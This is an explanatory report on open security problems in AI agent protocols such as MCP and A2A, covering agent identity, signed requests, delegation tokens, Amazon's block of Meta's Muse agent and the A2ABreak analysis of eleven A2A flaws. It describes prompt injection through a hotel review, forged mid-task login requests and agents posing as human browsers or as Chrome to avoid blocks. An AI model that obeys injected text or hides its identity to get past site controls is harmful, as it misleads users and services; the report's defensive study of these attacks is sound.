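# Open research problems in securing AI agent communication protocols: identity, auditing and trust

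## What agent protocols do and what they leave to trust

An AI agent communication protocol is a shared set of rules by which AI agents exchange requests and results with tools and with one another. An agent here means software driven by a language model that takes actions to pursue a task. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trip, for which a chatbot can only write out the best plan, while an agent can also buy the tickets and book the hotels. An agent's principal is the person or organization on whose behalf it acts.

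The two best-known protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets one agent find another and give it a task. Both use security methods borrowed from the web, in which connections are encrypted and each party checks the credentials of whoever calls it directly. An agent asked by another agent to spend a person's money must therefore take a lot on trust.

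### Connecting agents to tools, then to each other

Before the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a developer who wanted a model to read a company's database or post to its chat system had to write a separate connector for each pairing of application and tool. Ten AI applications and fifty tools could need 500 connectors. If every application and tool follows one protocol, sixty implementations are enough. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (November 25, 2024) offered such a protocol.

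*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes three components of MCP: host, client and server. The host is the AI application. It contains a client, which sends requests to servers, and each server gives access to a tool or data store. The client first requests a list of what a server offers. The model then chooses a tool from that list, the client sends the call, and the server returns a result. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted MCP in early 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic donated it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, which placed it in the new Agentic AI Foundation. By then developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The protocol has since changed a good deal, including its rules on authorization.

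Google launched A2A in April 2025 to connect agents that separate companies build and run. It donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation that June, and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, became final on March 12, 2026 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). On August 17, 2026, A2A moved into the same foundation as MCP. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) presented the move as a push toward systems in which companies can swap one AI provider for another.

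More than 150 organizations back A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). That count measures interest more than use, but the foundation also names deployments. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, its operating system's built-in assistant, and the agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to such assistants so users can start messages and calls through them.

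People usually distinguish the protocols by direction. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) calls MCP vertical because it runs from an agent down to its tools, and A2A horizontal because it runs between peers. It also describes a difference in trust, since an MCP server is a subordinate under the host's control, while an A2A agent is autonomous. That difference is less clear for the many MCP servers that now run remotely on machines belonging to someone else, where the host controls which tools it calls but cannot see what the server does with the call. The contrast still holds for what each protocol was designed to do, and a single agent will often use both.

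### One trip, in six stages

Suppose a user asks an AI travel agent, A, to book a trip from San Francisco to New York. A does not sell flights, so it delegates the booking to a second agent, B, run by another company. B finds a flight and calls a payment service, C, to charge the user's card. B might reach C as an MCP tool or as another A2A agent. The A2A Project's *What is A2A* uses a similar case to motivate the protocol, with separate agents for flights, hotels, local tours and currency.

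The exchange between A and B goes through six stages in the model that Lotfi and colleagues built from the A2A specification:

1. Discovery. A fetches B's agent card, a short structured document that states B's identity, skills, address and login requirements. By convention the card sits at a fixed path on B's web domain, though A can also get it from a registry. B's operator writes the card, and signing it is optional.
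2. Authentication. A presents a credential of a kind that the card lists, such as an API key (a long secret string) or an access token. This happens hop by hop, meaning that A proves itself to B, and B later proves itself separately to C.
3. Initiation. A sends a message in ordinary language. B may answer it at once, or it may open a task, a unit of work with its own identifier that both sides can refer to later.
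4. Execution. B works on the task. A can ask for the status at intervals, hold a connection open for updates, or give B an address to which B sends notifications.
5. Interruption. B may pause to request more information or a fresh login. In an example in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the client sends only "Book me a flight", and the remote agent marks the task as needing input and asks where the traveler wants to fly from and to. Once the client replies, work resumes. Nothing limits how often this loop can repeat.
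6. Termination. The task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected, and accepts no further messages. If all went well, A receives what the specification calls an artifact, here perhaps an itinerary with a booking number.

Throughout these stages A never sees how B works. The specification calls this guiding principle opaque execution. Agents cooperate using declared abilities and exchanged information, without sharing their reasoning, plans or tools. According to Ghumare, the client sees only a card, a task identifier and the task's successive states. There are good commercial reasons for this choice, since competing companies can connect their agents without exposing how the agents work or adopting each other's software.

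A must therefore take B's result largely on trust. If B returns a fare of $640, A cannot tell from the protocol whether B compared airlines or took the first offer, whether it passed the traveler's passport number to a subcontractor, or whether the booking exists. Lotfi and colleagues find no mechanism in A2A that lets a client verify what a remote agent does with a task or with the credentials it collects.

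Giving B a task differs from buying a ticket on an airline's website, even though both hide their software. The website's developers decided in advance what each request means, and the buyer usually knows which company runs the site. B receives a goal in words and chooses how to achieve it, which can include hiring another agent that neither A nor the user has heard of.

### What TLS, signatures and tokens establish

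TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the encryption behind every web address that begins with "https". It keeps outsiders from reading or altering traffic between two machines. It also lets the calling machine check, through a certificate from a recognized authority, that the other machine controls the domain name it uses. Usually only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS both sides do. The A2A specification requires this kind of encryption for agents in production. But TLS protects only the connection between two machines, so once B has decrypted A's message, TLS can't help C find out what A wrote.

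A digital signature protects a document instead. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer's software uses the private key to compute a short value from the document, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key produced that value for exactly this document. Changing one character makes the check fail. AG2's *Card Signing*, documentation for a toolkit for building agents, explains that a signature, unlike TLS, travels with an agent card, so it still holds after a client has stored the card or received it through a registry. A signature cannot make the content true. If a company signs a card advertising expert flight booking, the signature proves only that the company made the claim, provided the reader already has good reason to connect the key with that company.

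An access token is a piece of data, usually short-lived, that lets its holder use a service within stated limits. OAuth 2.0 is the web's main standard for issuing such tokens. In its best-known form, a user logs in at an authorization server and approves what an application may do. The server then gives the application a token to attach to each request, so the user never has to give the application a password. In another form, called client credentials, an application gets a token for itself with no user present. A2A allows both forms. Most tokens work for anyone who holds them, so a thief can use a stolen token until it expires or someone revokes it.

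These tools mainly establish who a party is (authentication) and what it may do (authorization). When B calls C, for example, they show that the caller is B and that B may submit charges. This is often enough for ordinary web commerce.

Provenance and attestation also matter for agents. Provenance is the record of where a message, or a part of it, came from and what changed it. The destination in B's request may come from the user, the price from an airline's page, and the account to be paid from an email that B read while preparing the request. A request can pass every authentication and authorization check even when its contents come from untrustworthy sources. Attestation is a signed statement by a third party or by hardware about an agent's software or abilities. For instance, a testing company might attest that B runs a particular version of its booking program.

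The table lists the information C should have before it charges the card, assuming that B connects over TLS with a valid token that B obtained for itself.

| What C needs to know | What TLS and the token show |
| --- | --- |
| Is the caller B? | Yes, unless someone has stolen B's token |
| May B submit charges to C at all? | Yes, within the token's limits |
| For which user is B acting? | Nothing |
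| Did that user approve this trip at this price? | Nothing |
| Did A pass the job to B, and with what limits? | Nothing; A's credential went only as far as B |
| Who supplied the amount and the account to be paid? | Only that B sent them |
| What software does B run, and is it fit for the job? | Nothing |
| What evidence will exist if the user disputes the charge? | C's own record of a call from B |

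An OAuth token issued through a user login would fill in the third row, because it can identify the user who approved it. But the user would have had to approve B directly, and in the example the user has dealt only with A. B could also include the user's name and A's instructions in its message to C, but C would then be relying on B for the information it wants to check.

### Why ordinary web security falls short

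Part of the problem is that agents send each other ordinary language. A conventional payment request has fixed fields for the amount, currency and payee, and C's software can check each against a rule. The receiving model has to interpret ordinary language, and any sentence in it, including one written by a stranger, can change what the model does. If B reads hotel reviews while planning the trip, and one review contains text phrased as an order, B may follow it. This is called prompt injection, where an agent wrongly follows text in material it reads as if it were an instruction. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the text arrives over a secure connection, and neither does checking B's identity, because B really did send the resulting request.

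Agents also delegate too late for the usual precautions. When two companies link their systems conventionally, their engineers know months ahead which partner will call which service, and they agree on permissions. Lotfi and colleagues list these manually negotiated trust assumptions, along with custom connectors and private message formats, among the burdens that A2A is meant to remove. Losing the connectors does no harm, but the negotiation, however slow, was when somebody asked who the other party was and what it should be allowed to do. With A2A, A may pick B from its card seconds before handing over the task, and B may pick C after that. The result is a delegation chain, in which a principal authorizes one agent, which authorizes another, and so on. When the user speaks to A, nobody can list who will be in the chain.

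AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that version 1.0 of A2A requires an authorization check on every operation, so a client that lists B's tasks should see only those it is entitled to see. But each agent defines its own authorization model. B can enforce its rule about what A may do, and C can enforce its rule about what B may do, without either rule mentioning the user.

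Combining protocols adds to this. A may give B the task over A2A, and B may call C over MCP, a division of labor that the specification describes. The two connections have separate logins, and information that A attached to the task does not pass into the MCP call unless B's developer arranges it. An application that uses several MCP servers at once can also run a tool from the wrong provider, even if each server is secure on its own. Anbiaee and colleagues measured how often this happened in one such application. They trace the problem to MCP not requiring a check that a tool belongs to the provider it is supposed to come from.

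C, and the user whose card C is about to charge, need answers to four questions. The first is who is acting. A credential may identify B's operator without showing which of its many agents made the call, or whether it was an agent at all. The second is whom they are acting for. The answer has to stay intact through every handover between the user and C, and B should not be able to make it up. The third is whether an instruction reflects the user's wishes or text that B picked up while working. The fourth is what record there will be. The A2A specification recommends audit trails for sensitive operations but does not require them, and A, B and C each keep separate logs under their own administrators. If the user says a month later that she never agreed to a $640 flight, someone will have to reconcile those logs, and any of the three companies may have a reason to edit its own.

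## Amazon's block of Meta's shopping agent: identifying an unfamiliar agent

On the night of September 20, 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal AI agent (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Meta had launched Muse in the United States twelve days earlier. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon's site saw a pop-up warning that an unauthorized AI agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon had already asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had declined, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026).

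Muse reached Amazon through an ordinary web browser, without MCP or A2A. The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (2026) explains that Muse connects to a service's public API where one exists and otherwise operates the website as a person would. Amazon therefore received a customer's login and a series of page requests, with no agent card or agent credential to check.

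### What Amazon and Meta said

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports three complaints from Amazon: Meta never told Amazon that Muse would use the store, Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and it appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Amazon's spokesperson added that food delivery apps and online travel agencies normally need a business's agreement before they sell on its behalf, and that Muse has the same obligation.

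Meta did not respond to reporters in September and declined to comment in November, so the closest it has come to a reply is text it published before the block. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) states that Muse cannot see people's passwords or payment methods. Credentials go into secure storage on a cloud machine dedicated to each user, and a separate agent called Sentinel must approve everything Muse sends to the internet. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026), citing Meta's engineering account, adds that the model handles only placeholders for the credentials and that Sentinel swaps in the real ones as a request leaves the machine.

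Both companies could be right about the credentials, because "Muse" could mean either the language model, which by Meta's description never holds a password, or the whole service, which does store credentials, as Meta says. Search Engine Journal found no independent check of Meta's design in the coverage up to September 22, and no published evidence for Amazon's claim. Meta also promised a later version in which only the user holds the encryption key, so that even Meta cannot access the data. This suggests that Meta could in principle access it in the launch version.

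Hiding a password from the model protects against a prompt injection that tricks the model into revealing it. But Amazon still receives a valid customer login and cannot tell from it whether the customer or the agent is using the account. *Back to the Future*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts". If a service can't verify who attempted a transaction, it can't hold anyone accountable for it, which matters most for payments and health records. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

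NIST admits that this is harder for consumer services than inside a company, because a retailer has almost no control over the identities of its customers' agents. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but that work is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing their logins with agents until the secure method is also easy. With Muse, for example, typing in a password takes seconds and needs no cooperation from Amazon, and Meta plans to add support for the password manager 1Password so that Muse can use logins people already have.

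### Why anyone can copy an agent's name

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) require an agent to put "Agent/[agent name]" in the user agent string of every request, a short text that identifies the software asking for a web page. Agents must not imitate human typing or bypass tests that tell computers from people. They must answer truthfully if asked whether they are human, and stay away if Amazon asks them to. PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026) reports that the version of August 14, 2026 contained the same rules. Muse does not identify itself this way. Meta said at launch that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity".

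The sender writes the user agent string, and the receiving site cannot verify it. If Amazon admitted Muse by accepting every request labeled "Agent/Muse", the developer of another bot could use the same label. Amazon could not tell the two apart, because the label does not depend on a secret that only Meta holds. A long serial number would be no better, since every site that Muse visited would learn it. An agent can also use another program's name to hide that it is an agent. Amazon is suing Perplexity, whose Comet browser shops for its users, and alleges in the complaint, quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, that Comet's agent identifies itself as Google Chrome.

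A digital signature would stop other software from posing as Muse, but it would not make Muse identify itself. Meta has little incentive to have it do so, because an agent that gives Amazon its name is easier to refuse. Amazon uses its robots.txt file to ask certain automated visitors to stay out, and Search Engine Journal counted 99 named agents that are asked to stay off the whole site, including GoogleAgent-Shopping. Amazon detected Muse even though the agent did not identify itself, and it has not explained how. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine assumes that Amazon recognized patterns in Muse's traffic, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

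Money is also a large part of the dispute. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that by late November the companies were negotiating a way to connect Muse to Amazon's store, and that the main issues were advertising and search results. Amazon's advertising business brings in $68.6 billion, and an agent that goes straight to a product could bypass the ads. Reliable identification would help Amazon enforce any terms the companies agree on, but it doesn't give either company a reason to agree.

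### A signed request, step by step

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called Web Bot Auth for automated clients that want to prove whom they belong to. The group builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general method for signing web requests that the IETF published in 2024 as RFC 9421. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, add a way for a website to find the signer's key. If Meta adopted the method for Muse, a request to Amazon would go like this:

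1. Key publication. Meta lists its public key in a directory at a fixed address on a domain that it controls. TLS shows anyone who fetches the directory that it came from that domain.
2. Selection. Meta's software chooses which parts of the request to sign. It might choose the name of the site, the path of the page, the method (whether the request reads a page or submits something) and a digest, a short value computed from the body of the request. It adds the time of signing, an expiry time, an identifier for the key and perhaps a nonce, a random value for a single use.
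3. Signing. The software writes all this into one block of text in a prescribed format and signs the block with the private key. It then sends the request with the signature, the list of signed parts and a header called Signature-Agent that points to the key directory.
4. Verification. Amazon's server fetches the directory, or uses a saved copy, and finds the right key. It rebuilds the block of text from the request that it actually received and checks the signature against it. The server rejects the request if the check fails or the signature has expired, and it can reject a nonce that it has seen before.
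5. Decision. Amazon looks up what it allows agents from that domain to do. The signature has no bearing on that policy.

Someone who recorded this request could not use the signature at another shop or for a different order. If the signature expired after one minute, they could resend the identical request within that minute, unless Amazon kept track of nonces. This protection depends on which parts of the request Meta chooses to sign in step 2. If Meta signed only the site's name and the times, the same signature would be valid for a request to view a kettle and a request to buy a hundred kettles. Signing the body as well prevents this, but an intermediate server that rewrites the body for harmless reasons will then break valid signatures.

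A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed those parts of the request, and that the domain lists the matching public key. Amazon can conclude that Meta's software sent the request only if Meta controls the domain and nobody else has the key. The signature does not show which customer the agent serves, whether the customer wanted the purchase, which model made the choice, or whether a prompt injection influenced that choice. It does not prove that an AI agent made the request, because a person could sign one with the same key. It also does not prove that the signer is honest, because a fraudster can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly.

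The standard is behind schedule. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* lists April 2026 as the working group's date for submitting finished authentication specifications for approval, along with a way to convey additional information about bots. Meunier and Major published the first working-group version of their draft on September 1, three weeks before Amazon's block.

### What an agent identifier should refer to

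According to the IETF announcement of the working group, a bot may want to authenticate as belonging to a company or developer, or as part of a product. Neither identifies a particular agent. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by October, Herrera reports, and each Muse has its own virtual machine. If they all sign with one Meta key and a single Muse starts placing fraudulent orders, Amazon can't tell from the signatures which one to block, so it must block every Muse or none. If each Muse has its own key, Amazon can block the bad one, but it then has to handle millions of keys and needs someone to vouch that each belongs to Meta.

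Amazon's rule doesn't make clear what "agent name" means. Its example, "Agent/AmazonAgent", looks like a product name, but users can name their Muse, so the term could also mean the name a user chose.

An identifier could refer to at least five things. An instance is one running copy of the software. A model version is a particular release of the language model. A deployment is a model configured as a service, with its own instructions, tools and permissions. The operator is the company or person running the agent, and the user is the person the agent works for. The table shows what happens to each kind of identifier when the agent changes.

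| The name refers to | After a model update | After someone copies the agent | When the agent starts helpers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instance | The restarted agent has a new name and no history | Each copy needs its own name and key | Each helper has its own name, and only a separate record links it to its parent |
| Model version | The name changes, even if nothing else does | All copies share the name, even at rival companies | Helpers share the name only if they run on the same model |
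| Deployment | The name stays the same, though behavior may change | Copies within the service share the name; a copy set up elsewhere needs a new one | The operator's own helpers can share the name; another company's cannot |
| Operator | The name stays the same | The name stays the same unless someone else runs the copy | The name covers only the operator's own helpers |
| User | The name stays the same | Both copies appear to be one person | Every helper appears to be the user |

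No single row covers everything a shop has to decide. Amazon would negotiate with an operator, but to stop one malfunctioning agent it needs to identify the instance. A safety test is evidence about a deployment running a particular model version, and much weaker evidence about the operator's next product. The charge goes to a user. So a request probably needs several names with reliable links between them, showing, for example, that an instance belongs to a deployment Meta operates and is working for a particular customer. Keeping those links intact when one agent hands work to another is a separate problem, discussed in the A2A delegation case.

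The piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues for an agent identity that names the specific running software and is linked to a human principal, and it says none of this needs a research breakthrough. That seems right for the keys and signatures, which are well understood. It is less convincing for what the names should mean, because there is no accepted rule for how much a deployment may change before its old name becomes misleading. A new model version is an obvious change, but a developer can alter an agent's behavior just as much by editing its instructions or adding a tool. Muse also learns from its user's conversations, so two instances with identical software will come to behave differently. An identifier computed from everything that affects an agent's behavior would change many times a day, too often to serve as a name, while a stable one could cover an agent that has become quite different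 from the one somebody tested.

Unlike a person, an agent can be copied, and whoever copies its files may also get its private key. Two agents can then sign under one name. Special hardware can keep the key from leaving a machine, but a copy running elsewhere could still send requests to that machine for signing if the operator has not restricted who may do so.

### Three ways to issue identities

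Large companies already have a way to identify their own software. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) names workloads, or running pieces of software, within a trust domain, a set of systems under one administration that accept the same identity authority. When a program starts, a local service checks facts about it, such as which machine it is on and which software package it came from. If these match a registered entry, the program receives a short-lived certificate or token bearing its name, which the system automatically replaces before it expires. An agent identified this way needs no permanent password that it could leak. Identical copies commonly get the same name, so SPIFFE often identifies a deployment rather than an individual copy.

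WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is an IETF effort to make such identities work across several systems. It binds a workload's credential to a key that the workload uses to prove the credential is its own, so a stolen credential is useless without the key. IETF meeting notes show that the credential format was still unfinished in July 2026, though its editors hoped to complete it before the next meeting.

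NIST recommends SPIFFE and OAuth as starting points for agents inside enterprises, but they fit a case like Muse less well. Amazon could check a SPIFFE credential from Meta only after agreeing to accept Meta's identity authority, and it would have to do the same for every other company whose agents visited its store. It would also be trusting Meta's claim about what the program was.

Domain-based keys, which Web Bot Auth uses, need no such agreement. Any website can look up the key of a bot it has never seen before, because the domain name system already connects names with the parties who control them. But the site learns little from this lookup. A well-known company risks its reputation when its bots use its domain, but anyone can buy a new domain for a few dollars, and domains lapse and change hands.

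Decentralized identifiers are designed to avoid dependence on a single naming authority. The holder of a key creates an identifier, and a public document lists the keys that are currently valid for it, so the identifier can stay the same when its holder changes keys or hosting companies. Anyone can create any number of identifiers, so an identifier alone provides no information about its holder. Other parties supply that information in verifiable credentials, which they sign. Meta might state that it operates the agent, and a testing company might add an attestation. Of the three designs, only this one is made to carry facts from several independent sources, but it requires Amazon to decide which issuers to trust for which claims and to check whether any issuer has withdrawn a statement. There are also many competing methods for looking up the identifiers, and some still rely on domain names.

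For a shop facing an unfamiliar agent, domain keys look like the most practical place to start, since they require the least from both sides. Meta could also combine the methods: use workload identity internally to decide which machines may have their requests signed, sign the requests under its own domain, and attach a credential from an outside issuer when Amazon wants to know more than the operator's name.

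### Who is responsible after the credential expires

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft, but they are a poor basis for settling a dispute months later. A participant whom the draft minutes identify as Naveed Ihsanullah raised this problem at an IETF session on agent communication in Vienna on July 23, 2026. He pointed out that the proposed working group wanted agents' actions to be auditable, but sessions end and credentials expire, and an audit is useful only if it can identify who was responsible. The group planned to leave identity to the WIMSE and OAuth efforts, whose credentials are for a running program and do not name a durable owner. He asked whether durable ownership would be on the list of missing pieces and, if not, who was covering it. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record no answer.

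Suppose a Muse with its own key buys a bicycle in March and the customer disputes the charge in September. By then the credential has expired, the virtual machine may be gone, and Meta has replaced the key in its directory. Amazon can no longer verify the signature if that is all it saved, and even if it also saved the public key, it still has to show that the key belonged to Meta in March. Someone would need to keep a dated record of which key belonged to which deployment, who operated it, and when responsibility passed to another party. The record would have to remain available even if a company were sold or a domain lost. It is an open question who should keep it and for how long.

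It is also unclear whom the record should name. In the Vienna session's chat, Thomas Hardjono asked whether the planned framework would deal with agent ownership for purposes of legal liability. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered a related question on August 4, 2026, when it threw out an order that Amazon had won against Perplexity. It ruled that under anti-hacking law the shopper, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's site. But Comet runs on the shopper's own computer, while Muse runs on a cloud machine that Meta provides, and the court left open what would follow if Perplexity exercised more control over the agent. Naming only one owner would prejudge that question, so it would be safer to record both the operator and the user who gave the instruction.

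### Tracking, and what it costs to prevent it

Durable identifiers make people easy to track. If a Muse signed with the same personal key everywhere, a pharmacy, a bookshop and a job site could compare their records and build a profile of its user, even if she had used a different email address at each. The added harm is small when she is logged in to Amazon, which already knows who she is, but much larger when her agent is only browsing, which a person can do today without giving a name.

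The simplest remedy is to sign with the operator's key and let millions of users share it, but Amazon then cannot single out one abusive agent by its signature. The protection is also uneven, because someone who runs an agent on her own domain doesn't share a key with other users and can still be identified by her agent's signature.

Pseudonyms are more flexible. An issuer could give each agent a different identifier for every shop, so that a shop could recognize a returning agent but two shops couldn't use the identifiers to match their records. A shop could ban a pseudonym, but the ban wouldn't apply at other shops, and the agent could evade it by getting a new pseudonym unless the issuer limited how many it could obtain. The issuer may also know which pseudonyms belong to the same agent, in which case it holds the profile that the scheme was meant to prevent.

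With selective disclosure, an agent shows only some of the statements in a credential. It might reveal that a registered company operates it and that its user is an adult, but withhold the user's name. In simple versions, the issuer's signature is the same at every visit, so sites can use it to link the visits. The agent can avoid this by using a new credential each time, which requires the issuer to issue a great many, or by using newer cryptography to prove that it has a valid signature without showing it. Even then, an unusual combination of disclosed facts can identify someone.

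Anonymous tokens offer the most privacy. An issuer can sign a token without seeing its contents, so neither the issuer nor the shop can later link it to a particular agent. The shop learns only that an issuer it trusts has approved the visitor. The Web Bot Auth group seems to take the idea seriously. The agenda for its July meeting set aside 40 minutes for a proposal on anonymous bot authentication, as much as for the signature draft (IETF, 2026). But nobody can trace such a token to find the agent's owner after a fraud. As a compromise, a third party could keep the owner's real identity confidential and reveal it only in a dispute. Users would then have to trust that party to resist hackers and improper demands.

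None of these schemes hides users from the operator of their agent. Meta says it does not share Muse conversations or the data on a user's machine with its advertising systems. But according to Search Engine Journal, Meta also discloses that a person's use of Muse can influence the ads they see.

Shops could let agents read product pages with an anonymous token and require them to identify their operator and user only when placing an order, which needs a payment and usually a delivery address anyway. Amazon would still have reason to object, because a competitor's agent could use the same kind of token to collect prices. Amazon could slow both agents down, but it could not tell the competitor's agent from a shopper's.

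## Delegation in the A2A protocol: losing track of the original user

Amazon dealt with Muse directly, but in the trip example C gets the request to charge the card from B, and A2A gives C no reliable way to learn about A or the user. In September 2026, Lotfi and colleagues analyzed this gap as one of eleven flaws in the protocol, all of which an attacker can exploit without violating the protocol.

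### An attacker who obeys the specification

Lotfi and colleagues tested the text of the A2A 1.0.0 specification, whereas most security testing looks for mistakes in a program. They chose the text because every program that follows it has the same gaps. Their attacker has valid credentials, cannot break encryption and sends only messages that the specification permits. They assume that everyone, including the attacker, obeys all the specification's rules, whether marked MUST, SHOULD or MAY, and turns on every optional safeguard, such as signed agent cards. They count a flaw only if none of the rules prevents the attack and the attack defeats a security goal stated in the specification.

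The method, called A2ABreak, turns the specification into a finite-state machine, which is a list of the situations a system can be in (states) and the events that move it from one to another (transitions). "Working" and "waiting for a login" are two states of an A2A task. The analysis had four steps:

1. Extraction. A language model went through the specification once for definitions and once for rules. After merging duplicates and checking each item against the source, the researchers had 929 statements.
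2. Modeling. Only 283 of the statements describe a state or a change of state. Most of the rest concern the fields in a message. The software built a machine for each of A2A's six stages, joined them and removed repetition, which left 37 states and 76 transitions.
3. Search. Claude Opus 4.6 examined the machine for weaknesses such as a sensitive step with no authorization check. Five runs produced 17 distinct candidates.
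4. Verification. The model then tried to refute each candidate by replaying the attack state by state and searching the specification for a rule that would stop it. It rejected one. Three of the authors reviewed the other 16, confirmed 11, found one duplicate and threw out four because existing rules already prevented them.

One complete run cost $40.97 in model fees, and a person needed about 15 minutes or less to check each finding. This makes it practical to repeat the analysis whenever A2A changes, whereas earlier work on mobile phone standards took about 2,800 hours of expert annotation.

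The researchers also ran a zero-shot comparison, giving Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification and asking it directly for attacks. Two runs produced nine candidates, all of which failed verification, mainly because the model had overlooked rules that block them. This is good evidence that the state machine helps, though the comparison was uneven. The direct approach got two runs, while the state machine approach got five, and verification partly consists of reconstructing an attack in a state machine that the model had not seen when it proposed the attack.

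### What the 73.3% and 84.6% measure

Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real. Leaving out the duplicate, 11 of 15 were real, or 73.3%. Recall is the share of real flaws that a method finds, and the F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Lotfi and colleagues report an F1 of 84.6% but don't state the recall. With a precision of 73.3%, that F1 requires a recall of 100%, which would mean that the method missed nothing.

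But nobody knows how many flaws A2A has, and the paper describes no independent list to measure against. A recall of 1 makes sense only if it counts just the real flaws among the method's own 17 candidates. It then means that the automated check discarded no real flaw, and it doesn't account for flaws that the search never proposed. The automated check also did little to filter out false candidates, since human reviewers caught four of the five. If the researchers had skipped the check and accepted every candidate, precision would have been 11 out of 16, or 68.8%, and F1 would have been 81.5%.

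A2A may have more flaws than the paper found. The researchers tested their modeling steps on 14 older protocols whose state machines experts had already drawn, and recovered 210 of 297 transitions. If the A2A model is missing a similar share, the search would have missed any flaws in that part of the protocol.

The 73.3% also depends on the judgment of three authors who applied their own criteria. The evidence is stronger for three of the flaws, because the researchers wrote formal models and used software to check them exhaustively within set limits. Each model included A2A's existing protections and still allowed the attack, but adding the missing safeguard removed it. These results apply to the A2A specification provided that the models match it.

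### The eleven flaws

| Stage | Flaw | What A2A fails to ensure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | Unattested skill claims | That an agent has the skills on its card |
| Discovery | Card-signing keys | That clients know which signing keys to trust |
| Initiation | Cross-client context injection | That only a conversation's owner can add tasks to it |
| Execution | Updates after revocation | That an open stream of updates stops when access ends |
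| Execution | Results sent in pieces | That the pieces arrive complete and unaltered |
| Execution | Simultaneous access | That a task stays the same between a check and the action that relies on it |
| Execution | Notification addresses | That the address for updates belongs to the client |
| Interruption | Growing permissions | That a mid-task login grants no more than the task needs |
| Interruption | Multi-hop identity loss | That agents further along know who the user is |
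| Interruption | Circular delegation | That agents do not end up waiting for each other |
| Interruption | No timeout | That a paused task eventually ends |

Interruption is the smallest stage in the model but contains four of the eleven flaws. A login request made at this stage may have to pass back through several companies.

Lotfi and colleagues reported context injection and multi-hop identity loss, which they consider the most severe, to the A2A project and proposed repairs. They write that A2A's technical steering committee has responded and is working with them on changes to the specification, but they do not say which repairs, if any, it has accepted.

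### A login request with no sender

Suppose C cannot charge the card until the user logs in at her bank and approves the payment. C pauses its task and sends B a request for her approval, B passes the request back to A, and A shows it to the user.

By then nothing in the request identifies C. A2A agents authenticate hop by hop, so A can verify only that the request came from B. The request has no field for the agent that raised it, the user the chain serves, or the number of agents in between. The user sees A, an agent she trusts, asking her to log in at her bank. The request would look the same to her if B had invented it.

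The bank cannot help much either, because it sees a customer approving access but does not learn which agent will use it or how the request began. The credential then passes back through A and B. If it works for anyone who holds it, B can keep a copy and use it again later. The specification requires agents to protect such credentials, but A cannot deliver one to the right agent alone without knowing which agent asked for it.

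Honest agents create the same problem. Even if B is a reputable company and C really needs the approval, the user has to decide without knowing who will get access to her account. Many people would probably approve because they recognize A.

### Carrying the chain in a token

Lotfi and colleagues want the user's identity and the list of agents to travel in a signed token, and they want A2A to require this information in every request for a login. They suggest OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard from 2020 for trading one access token for another. For the trip it could work like this:

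1. The user logs in at an authorization server and approves A. The server gives A a token for calling B that identifies her as the subject, the person for whom the work is done.
2. A sends B the task with this token.
3. B presents the token to the server, proves its own identity and asks for a token to use at C.
4. The server checks that A's token is genuine and meant for B, and that its policy lets B call C for this user. It then issues a new token.
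5. C checks the server's signature and reads the token.

Without its signature and dates, the token that C receives might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "https://agent-c.example",
  "scope": "charge-card",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://agent-b.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://agent-a.example"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer "sub" is the user, and "aud" (audience) is C, the only service that should accept the token. The outer "act" (actor) claim identifies B, the current caller, and the one nested inside it identifies A, which called B. If C called a fourth agent, the next token would have C as the outer actor, with B and A nested inside. B cannot remove A without invalidating the server's signature.

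Under the standard, C bases its decision only on the user and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as information. So C can record that A took part, but the standard doesn't provide for a rule such as "refuse anything that passed through A". The token also shows only that the server approved each exchange, not that B passed on A's instructions faithfully.

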